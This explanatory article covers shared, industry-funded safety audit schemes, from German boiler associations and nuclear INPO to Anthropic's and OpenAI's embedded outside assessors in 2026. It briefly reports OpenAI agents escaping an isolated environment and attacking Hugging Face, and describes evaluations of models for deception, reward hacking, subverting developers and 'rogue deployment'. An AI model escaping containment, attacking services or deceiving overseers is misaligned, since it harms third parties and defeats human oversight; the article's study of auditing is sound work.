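# Industry-funded shared safety audit schemes for frontier AI developers

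## What a shared audit scheme is and what it has to solve

In a shared audit scheme, several companies, usually competitors, jointly fund outside checks of their safety practices against common standards. Nuclear operators, chemical makers, airlines and clothing brands have all built similar schemes. Since 2025, people working on AI policy have proposed one for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

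One of the oldest examples began in Germany after a steam boiler exploded on 28 January 1865 in a brewery in Mannheim, in the Grand Duchy of Baden, killing the boiler attendant and seriously injuring four men. The boiler had a crack, water ran low, the pressure rose, and no one had spotted the fault in time. Prussian officials had inspected boilers regularly since 1856, but Baden had no inspections, according to *Technical Supervisory Association 1866*, from the Mannheim history trail Meile der Innovationen. On 6 January 1866, 22 Baden businessmen founded a company to inspect their own boilers and insure them. They had an English model to copy in the Manchester Steam Users Association, which TÜV Nord's *A brief history of the steam engine* describes as the world's first technical inspection association.

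Few boiler owners joined the association until 1868, when Baden's trade ministry issued a decree calling on all of them to do so. The association could only then employ an engineer, Carl Isambert, who toured the duchy and found wedged safety valves, design faults and owners who did not know how to run their boilers safely. He had far fewer complaints on his second tour. Within ten years Germany had twenty such associations, and around 1900 the German states began to hand their own inspection duties over to them. In the 1930s the associations took the name TÜV, a German abbreviation for "technical inspection association".

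TÜV Rheinland, one of the successor companies, reports 18 explosions among 60,000 German boilers in 1879 and 14 among 140,000 twenty years later, a fall from about 3 per 10,000 boilers to 1. These figures come from a company anniversary history. Inspection probably does not explain the whole fall, because engineers also agreed on common rules for materials testing and boiler-body calculations in the 1880s.

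### Audit, evaluation, certification, accreditation

An *audit* is an outside check of a company's claims and practices against a stated standard, using information that the public cannot see. The proposal *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives an early AI example. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR looked at the company's methods, test results and descriptions of safeguards. It also examined unredacted safety material so that it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues place this review on the lowest of four "assurance levels", their scale for how far a sceptical outsider can rely on a finding. The fuller kind of audit they have in mind, which covers a whole company, did not exist when they surveyed the field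 in December 2025.

A *model evaluation* is narrower than an audit and measures what a model can do or tends to do. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, test some models before release and have found safety problems that developers then dealt with. An audit may include evaluations, but a model can pass every test while its developer guards it poorly or runs a riskier model internally that no outsider has tested.

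*Certification* is a formal statement that a company or product met a standard when someone checked it. The nearest AI example is ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, under which companies of all kinds obtain certificates. Brundage and colleagues describe this sort of checking as mature, but find much less outside scrutiny of dangers peculiar to AI, such as theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work). They also warn that developers change their systems so often that a finding can mislead within days or weeks, which is a problem for certificates.

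*Accreditation* is the approval of an auditor or training programme by a body that sets requirements for it. For AI, this was still a proposal in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues want a programme to accredit frontier AI auditors, with tiers and specialist endorsements.

### Who hires the auditor

In the most familiar arrangement, called *auditee-pays*, each company chooses and pays its own auditor. Listed companies get their accounts checked this way. It is quick to set up because it needs only a contract between two parties. It also gives the company a lot of say over what the auditor examines and publishes.

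Alternatively, companies can set up a joint body with its own inspectors, as the Mannheim boiler owners did, or use *pooled payment*, in which they pay into a common fund that pays the auditors. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose pooled payment in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. Each leading AI company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this contribution at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company at the time. A non-profit would run the fund, which would pick the assessors. Some industries go further and create a *self-regulatory organisation*, an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members, sometimes under a government regulator.

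The state can also do the auditing itself, as Prussia did with boilers. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments could carry the main load for frontier AI, because most struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, they move slower than the developers, and putting all oversight in one institution concentrates power. They still want governments to set minimum requirements for auditors, supervise them and punish negligent or misleading audits. Several of these researchers work at organisations that assess AI models, so they have a stake in preferring private auditors, though their point about expertise seems hard to dispute.

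These arrangements can be combined. For example, a state can order companies to join a private scheme, or a joint body can set the standard while each member pays its own auditor. Every arrangement needs somebody to pay for it, and it is not obvious why a company would volunteer to help pay for checks on its rivals.

### Why competitors would pay together

Fear of being hurt by a rival's accident is a large part of why companies set up a shared scheme. When one company has an accident, customers, regulators and investors often cannot tell whether its rivals are any safer, so they judge the whole industry more harshly. In 2002 King, Lenox and Barnett called this a "reputation commons". Every firm draws on the industry's good name, as villagers draw on a shared pasture, and any one firm can ruin it. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) collects examples. In one study of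 car recalls, General Motors lost more market value when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars than the recalling company did. US nuclear operators set up a safety body after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant, and its founding chairman described each licensee as "a hostage of each other licensee".

Barnett and King then measured the effect in the US chemical industry. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. American chemical makers responded with Responsible Care, a safety and public outreach programme under their trade association. The programme's first parts came into force around the end of 1989. The researchers studied 92 smaller accidents between 1980 and 2000 and a sample of 735 firms with chemical operations. For each accident, they calculated how far the other firms' share prices strayed from their expected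 path over the next five days. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3% of their share price. The loss rose to about 1.1% between Bhopal and Responsible Care, and was negligible afterwards.

These movements are small, and the statistical models explain only 1% to 2% of the variation in share prices. Barnett and King think fear of a larger accident was part of the reason companies created the programme, and they do not claim that losses of this size drove the decision. They also tested whether investors had simply stopped thinking about Bhopal as the years passed, but time elapsed added nothing significant to the explanation. The study cannot show whether the plants became safer, because share prices reflect investors' expectations about profits, and a good public relations campaign could move them too.

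One careless company may harm an industry's reputation more than an average would suggest. *Weak Links and the Management of Reputational Interdependencies*, a case study of European chlorine companies, treats industry reputation as increasingly a "weak link" good, meaning that it depends on the weakest contributor. If that is right, nine careful companies gain little from their care while a tenth is careless, so they have good reason to want the tenth in the scheme.

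Customers and insurers add more practical pressure for audits. After the Bhopal disaster, underwriters became reluctant to cover anything involving chemicals, including operations that posed no hazard to the public. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers now exclude AI harms altogether because they have so little information for pricing the risk. Audits would give them some of that information. Shared audits also save work for customers and developers. If a bank, a hospital and a ministry all want to use the same model, they can rely on one assessment they all trust instead of each investigating the model separately and asking the developer similar questions.

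The threat of regulation, which can be blunt, is another motive. The US government could not establish which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee to fund the clean-up. A careful firm that expects similar treatment may well prefer a private scheme. The German boiler owners had a similar motive. Meile der Innovationen observes that companies could keep state authority away from their operations when the associations took over inspection.

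### Free-riding, and clubs as an answer to it

These reasons explain why an industry would want a scheme, but not why any single company would pay for it. If the scheme reassures the public about the whole industry, a company that stays out benefits without paying. This is *free-riding*, or gaining from a scheme's effects without bearing a fair share of its costs. Barnett and King found the conditions for it under Responsible Care. An accident at a member firm did less damage to other firms, but when an accident happened, members' share prices were no better protected than those of firms outside the programme. A member can also free-ride by paying its dues but doing as little as it can get away with.

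The usual answer in economics is to give members something that outsiders cannot have. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, build on James Buchanan's 1965 theory of clubs. Members of a voluntary programme take on private costs and produce a public good for everyone, such as cleaner air. In return they get a club good, which one member can use without leaving less for the others, and which the club can withhold from non-members. The club good is mainly the programme's name. Regulators, neighbours and buyers can use it to learn something about a firm that they could not easily see for themselves.

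Their test case was ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Setting up the required system and getting an outside audit cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility. Members of a club like this spend far more on meeting the standard than on any payment to the sponsor. Potoski and Prakash compared about 3,700 US facilities subject to the Clean Air Act and concluded that certified facilities complied better with government rules than they would have without joining. The comparison accounted for each facility's past record and for the fact that joining was voluntary. It could not establish why the programme worked, but Potoski and Prakash guess that outside audits discourage deliberate violations and the management system catches those that come from ignorance.

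Potoski and Prakash mention, only in a footnote, that a club's name does little to distinguish good performers once everyone has joined. The two theories therefore conflict, because protecting a shared reputation requires every firm to join, while the reward for joining depends on some firms staying out. An industry with thousands of factories can go a long time before this becomes a problem. One with half a dozen companies reaches full membership almost at once, and members would then need some other reason to stay and do the work.

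### Bad members, dependent auditors, convenient rules

If its checks are weak, a scheme with a valuable name also tends to attract the firms that most need that name, a problem called *adverse selection*. ISO 14001 accepts any firm, however poor its record, if it pays for a system that can pass. If that cost is too low, it screens out no one. Barnett and King draw on the economics of signalling to set out what a scheme needs before outsiders can learn anything from membership. Joining must cost poor performers more than it is worth to them, and good performers must gain from it. Someone credible, usually a third-party auditor, must check compliance, and outsiders must be able to reward or punish individual firms. Responsible Care began without third-party certification, and earlier studies had found that its members cut pollution no faster than other firms.

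The auditor's independence is also a weak point. Arthur Andersen ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron, whose accounts it audited while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie worry about subtler conflicts of interest in AI. Assessors who once worked at a developer may still hold its shares, and others may hope for a job there. A pooled fund helps by ending direct payments from a company to its own auditor, but other ties remain. AI evaluators need a developer's goodwill to see its next model, and Brundage and colleagues point out that this alone may lead them to soften a conclusion. The fund also depends on its members' money. It can ignore one member that wants a lenient auditor, but it would struggle to refuse if they all did. There is little evidence on which way of paying auditors works best, apart from a field experiment with polluting factories in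 India.

Finally, someone has to write the rules, and the people who know the most about the subject tend to work for the members. Coglianese and Nash, in *Government Clubs*, find that all clubs face a tension between attracting members and upholding standards, since strict standards keep firms away and lax ones make the club's name worthless. The rules can end up weak even if everyone acts in good faith, because the easiest standard for competitors to agree on is whatever they all do already. Germany had no binding common standard for the boiler associations' first fifteen years, and inspectors decided for themselves what proper working order meant. AI has a similar gap. Brundage and colleagues write that developers' own safety policies often set a very high threshold for unacceptable risk and describe safeguards vaguely. This leaves an auditor with few specific claims to verify. Who sponsors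 the club may matter here, and *Green Clubs* (van 't Veld and Kotchen, 2010) uses an economic model to compare sponsorship by governments, industry and environmental groups.

### Five features to compare

Prakash and Potoski argue in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* that a voluntary programme's success depends on its design. Five design features most affect how severe the four problems are.

- **Who must join.** Membership can be voluntary, a condition of belonging to a trade association or doing business with certain customers, or a legal duty. The Mannheim association was voluntary and stayed small until a ministry leaned on boiler owners.
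- **Who pays, and by what formula.** Equal shares weigh most on small companies. A levy on revenue or capital spending follows size, and then the largest members may expect the largest say.
- **Who chooses the auditor.** This can be the company under audit, the joint body or a regulator. The choice matters even where the money comes from a pool, since a company that picks its own auditor can still shop for a gentle one.
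- **Who sees the report.** Managers may speak more freely if only the company and the scheme read it. But customers and insurers cannot reward a result that they never see.
- **What happens to a member that fails.** A scheme might demand repairs, publish the failure, charge more or expel the member. Competition law often stops an industry body from controlling or punishing its members, as Barnett and King note, and expulsion from a voluntary scheme costs a company only what the membership was worth to it.

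## How frontier developers arrange and pay for outside audits today

Frontier developers had no shared audit scheme in late 2026. Each company chose its own assessors and negotiated separately with each, so METR worked under one set of rules at Anthropic and prepared to work under another at OpenAI.

Outside evaluators had mostly tested models shortly before release. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* traces this practice to the launch of GPT-4. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of whether the model could work alone for long stretches, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems. Such tests reveal little about how a company trains, guards and uses its models.

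The plans grew more ambitious after July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to hosting *embedded assessors*, outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access to some of its internal systems and staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same and spoke of "employee-like access". Both companies then signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of 29 September between President Trump and six technology companies, which includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

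The two companies and their prospective assessors then had to agree on what an assessor could publish. Amodei had said that evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". But two people told Reuters, for The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, that both companies wanted strict control over publication as late as 5 October. By 8 October Anthropic seemed to have softened its position. Anthropic replied that this account did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

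Both companies feared that assessors would pass trade secrets to a rival. One remedy under discussion would have barred evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Such a rule would seriously hinder a shared scheme, because much of the scheme's value comes from having the same people inspect and compare several companies.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its first agreement for employee-like access on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may tell them whatever they would tell a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and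 details of the models' architecture.

Architecture is probably the exception that matters most for safety. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds it because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when an assessment really needs them. The embedded team also works apart from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

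METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

No other assessor had terms this good. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, describes three tiers of access:

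- Assessors in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- Assessors in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still redact, and they can challenge the redactions publicly.
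- The third tier adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights. METR is alone in it.

Anthropic has also engaged Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Faculty's work will include attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing whether they behave as intended and testing safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each plan to spend at least $1 billion on evaluation capacity over five years.

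This partnership fits poorly with Anthropic's own criteria for a good evaluator, which are expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Anthropic defines independence as holding no equity in the company being assessed and not depending on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic is paying Accenture, even though it has said that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Losing Anthropic's fees would probably have little effect on Accenture as a whole, but it might affect Faculty more. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has some interest in customers believing that the models are safe.

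Anthropic compares embedded assessors to the examiners whom regulators post inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank does not choose its examiners or negotiate with them over access.

### How much redaction can hide

In a separate project, published with redactions, METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been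 surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

Readers can do little to check that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the public has to trust METR's choice among them. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

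Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. This argument is hard to answer because it rests on safety as well as commercial secrecy. In some industries a published safety finding mostly helps rivals avoid accidents, but here it might also help them build more dangerous systems sooner.

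The terms of that project let Anthropic redact any non-public information, not just the categories in the October agreement. It is uncertain whether the narrower categories would have kept much more of the evidence public, because Anthropic counts information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive.

METR used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

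### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, OpenAI published ground rules that set four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle gives a developer time to fix the problems assessors find before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its protocols cover on-site security, disputes, conversations with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication.

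*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the non-profit research lab Transluce, describes the terms of the lab's assessment in unusual detail. Transluce staff have six weeks from early December to judge the quality of OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (finding a way to score well without doing the task properly). They can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw reasoning. They also receive selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and documents setting out OpenAI's case for safety.

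OpenAI must approve each embedded member of Transluce's staff, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access, and will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees the report before release and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about internal-only models. This leaves a large gap in the public report, because a developer may use its riskiest model internally for months before anyone outside can test it. The board committee, which has authority over the company, will still receive the complete findings.

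Apollo Research has more time. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the terms at length. Apollo will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out such subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
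4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Evidence could disprove these claims, which makes this pilot closer to an audit than most earlier outside testing. Apollo will publish two reports and can state which questions it could not assess. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

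Apollo has a stricter rule for information it learns from employees, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system failed for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no log of the failure, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it cannot report the failure. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also lets the company block publication of the kind of information that assessors go inside to learn.

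The plans with METR were less settled. OpenAI wrote that it "intended" to conduct two assessments. In the first, METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts), including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR would set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations had reached only a preliminary agreement on the second assessment, which would test OpenAI's monitoring systems.

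Goodfire hardly fits the definition of an auditor. Its researchers study the inner workings of models, and at OpenAI they will help monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI says the results are mainly for its own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders little independent assurance.

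### Altman's pledge and what OpenAI delivered

Many safety researchers objected that none of this amounted to the access Altman had promised. Transluce itself wrote that its access "is not comparable to" an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. When an employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation unless OpenAI has approved that employee in advance.

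Von Arx argues for interviewing employees because they can tell assessors what the assessors have missed. Access to internal messages serves a similar purpose, since assessors cannot request documents about a problem they don't know exists. Employees may keep their concerns to themselves if the company must be told about the conversation beforehand.

Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. OpenAI had fired him and two other safety employees, so he is hardly neutral, but few critics know as much about how these investigations work. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that the company chooses which staff some assessors may speak to and gives each assessor different terms. It also cited a footnote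 in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz thinks the programme may plausibly meet those commitments. He welcomes the choice of assessors, but notes that OpenAI mentioned the Accord and not Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

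The reply about standards is accurate, and Anthropic had said much the same in September. But Anthropic gave METR access close to an employee's despite the same lack of standards, so that lack alone cannot explain OpenAI's narrower terms. Some groundwork for a standard also exists. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If every assessor did this, readers could at least compare the terms.

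A harder problem is that nobody has settled how to measure the risks. Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), worries that talk of "auditing" is premature. Companies rarely make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. They report scores on tests of model behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. A standard for access would help assessors gather evidence, but they would still have to decide what counts as passing.

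### Who pays, and who does the work

Anthropic pays Accenture, as audited companies ordinarily do. Two of the non-profits, METR and Transluce, have different arrangements. METR takes no funding from Anthropic or other AI companies and is funded by individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. For its autumn assessment of Anthropic, it accepted free tokens for the company's models and used them mostly for data analysis. Transluce and its staff are taking no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and workspace.

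Donors and public bodies cover much of the cost of checking some of the world's richest start-ups. Developers therefore don't control the assessors' salaries, which is a real improvement over having them pay their own auditors. But assessors still need access, which a developer can narrow or refuse. Developers also gain the credibility of an outside assessment while paying for little beyond computing and desks. If philanthropic priorities change, the assessments could stop even if every developer wanted them to continue.

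A shortage of researchers may currently limit outside audits more than a shortage of money. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said the organisation was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the funds it had raised. Mother Jones reports that only three people, two from METR and one from another non-profit, Redwood Research, spent six days on site at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

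Confidentiality makes the shortage of assessors worse. If assessors at one developer cannot share what they learn with colleagues who work on another, their organisation needs a separate team for each company. METR has six people at Anthropic, and a similar arrangement at five developers would take thirty. A pooled fund could pay for more posts, but it could not quickly increase the number of people qualified to fill them.

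Anthropic's and Accenture's planned spending might help train such people. Anthropic's share, if spread evenly, would be at least $200 million a year, which is at least four times the most that Koivula and Tlaie expected any company to have to contribute to their pooled fund. Anthropic's spending covers building capacity as well as carrying out evaluations, so the two sums are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a leading developer could afford its share of a common fund.

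### What developers already do together

METR has shown that one assessor can examine the same question at several companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it used models and information from the participating developers, which according to Business Standard were Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined whether AI agents used inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR assessed companies rather than single models and designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, regardless of product releases. The exercise was close in form to a shared audit, but the developers did not jointly fund it.

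Frontier developers jointly fund the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The founding announcement required members to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and be willing to support the forum's joint work. The founders wanted the forum to advance safety research, identify good practices and share knowledge with governments, academics and other companies. They did not give it the job of inspecting members, and the announcement included no outside check on whether an applicant's commitment to safety was real.

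The AI Safety Fund, which the same four companies and several philanthropic donors announced in October 2023, comes closer to pooled payment. It began with more than $10 million, about a hundredth of what Anthropic alone now expects to invest with Accenture. The donors included the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, was its first administrator. The fund was set up to give grants to independent researchers, mainly for new ways to test models for dangerous capabilities. A grant might produce a test that an auditor later uses on one of the donor companies, but it does not pay anyone to examine that company.

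## Nuclear power: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The US nuclear industry has funded a shared audit scheme, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), since 1979. INPO sends teams to every commercial nuclear plant in the country, grades each plant and privately tells its chief executive what is wrong. It works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants and can shut them down. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) describes interest in INPO as a model for offshore drilling after that year's Gulf of Mexico oil spill.

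Utilities founded INPO in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident influenced their decision. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), every company that operates or is building a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has been a member ever since. INPO had 27 members in 2007.

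No law made utilities join INPO. They feared that one more accident anywhere would ruin them all, which is what INPO's first chairman meant by calling them hostages of each other. Under the Price-Anderson Act, all reactor operators also help to pay for a large accident at any one plant. In *Why is INPO far more effective than*, a blog post that strongly favours INPO over the NRC, Devanney argues that Three Mile Island made utilities realise they were insuring each other. He adds that it would be nearly impossible for a plant outside INPO to get insurance, so membership is voluntary only in theory.

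### How INPO evaluates a plant

INPO evaluates each plant about every two years. In 2007, an evaluation team had 15 to 20 people, including reactor operators and specialists from other utilities, staff from the host company, and a senior industry executive as adviser. Around a third of INPO's technical staff were on loan from members, typically for 18 to 24 months, and in 2006 the industry supplied more than 600 people for shorter assignments. Members benefit too, because their employees return having seen how other plants work.

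The team spends two weeks at the plant watching people work and reviewing operating data, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. The team covers operations, maintenance, engineering, radiation protection, chemistry and training, as well as matters that involve several departments, such as leadership and safety culture. It also watches operators handle exercises in a control room simulator.

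Team members judge the plant against "performance objectives and criteria" that INPO develops with the industry. These are broad statements of good practice that often go beyond the law. Austin (1988), a set of letters and field notes that a utility executive sent to the NRC, contains an example from the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. One objective was that managers should monitor and assess activities at the station. The 1985 team found that managers did too little day-to-day monitoring and coaching, and recommended that they observe operations and maintenance more often. A regulator would struggle to enforce a rule this loose, but experienced operators can apply it to each other.

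The utility then receives a written report on its strengths and weaknesses. It responds with specific commitments, which go into the final report, and the next team checks whether the fixes worked. At a closing meeting, INPO also gives the chief executive an overall rating from 1 (excellent) to 5 (safety margin substantially reduced). There, the team can also pass on impressions it cannot yet document. INPO began giving these overall assessments after its 1983 workshop for chief executives, because utility managers wanted to know more precisely how their plants compared with INPO's standards.

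Chief executives must also attend a meeting on the plant evaluations, according to Claims Journal. Reliabilityweb describes a closed session at INPO's annual conference where they see the results together. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal that he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear reactors but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units. He called the involvement of chief executives the key to INPO's success.

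Every utility is a member of the Institute, so only the rating can distinguish a good utility from the others. The rating is seen by the people whose respect a chief executive may care about most.

INPO has since moved away from giving every plant the same treatment. The NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report for the Convention*, published in May 2026 with a part written by INPO, describes full peer reviews by 18 to 25 people under the World Association of Nuclear Operators, INPO's international counterpart. Midway between these reviews, INPO makes a smaller visit with a basic team of four, adding people depending on how the plant is performing. Since 2014, INPO staff have also monitored plant data continuously, with each monitoring leader following about six stations. A scheme for AI would probably need similar monitoring from the start, because its audit findings would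 go out of date quickly.

### Accredited training and the bill

INPO separates inspection from the accreditation decision for training. INPO and industry staff assess each plant's training programmes, for jobs from reactor operator to chemistry technician, but the National Nuclear Accrediting Board decides whether a programme passes. At most two of the five members on a board can come from utilities. The others come from universities, training outside the nuclear industry and a list of NRC nominees.

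The board sometimes refuses to renew accreditation. In 2006, it renewed 148 of 160 programmes and put the other twelve, at two stations, on probation for six months. Both stations made costly improvements and then passed. Accreditation lasted four years then and now lasts six. The NRC accepts accreditation as a way to meet the legal requirements for training, so a utility that loses it may have a problem with the regulator as well as its peers.

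Members' dues provide most of INPO's budget, which was $81.6 million in 2007, or about $3 million per member on average. Under Koivula and Tlaie's proposed fund for AI assessments, each company would contribute at least three times as much. INPO's board, made up of utility executives, approves the dues every year. Each member's share depends on how many nuclear sites and reactors it has, not on its ratings, so a badly run plant pays no more than a good one of the same size, even though INPO gives it more help. Well-run utilities in effect subsidise their weakest peers, which makes sense if they expect to suffer for those peers' accidents.

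The dues also understate the cost, because the experts whom utilities lend could otherwise be working at their own plants.

### Sanctions, the insurer and the regulator

INPO increases pressure on a weak plant in stages. It may schedule visits more often, or assign a board of industry and INPO executives to review progress. If the utility does not respond, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the utility's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board of directors. The last resort is to suspend the utility's membership. As of 2007, INPO had never done this, but it said suspension would limit a utility's ability to get insurance.

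INPO can put financial pressure on utilities through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the utilities it covers. NEIL's members authorise INPO to share their evaluation reports with the insurer, which checks them for anything that could affect whether a plant is insurable. INPO therefore does not need to fine a utility for a bad report, because NEIL can see the report and stands to lose money if the plant breaks down.

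The NRC is the other source of pressure. Utilities usually keep INPO's reports private, but INPO encourages them to let NRC staff read the results at the plant. If INPO finds a legally reportable defect, it must make sure the NRC hears about it. INPO otherwise keeps some distance from the regulator, partly because members might hide problems from inspectors who seemed to be working for the government.

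### Peach Bottom

The two-reactor Peach Bottom plant was a test of these sanctions in the 1980s. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the board of Philadelphia Electric, which operated the plant, a letter marked "private and confidential" with a detailed history of what had gone wrong. Austin forwarded the letter to the NRC, so it ended up in the regulator's files.

INPO's team found clear evidence of falling standards as early as December 1984 and told the chief executive. A year later, INPO gave the plant a 5, the worst rating, and Pate wrote that the plant's standards were "unacceptably low". He also met privately with the company's two top executives to discuss an error with the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction.

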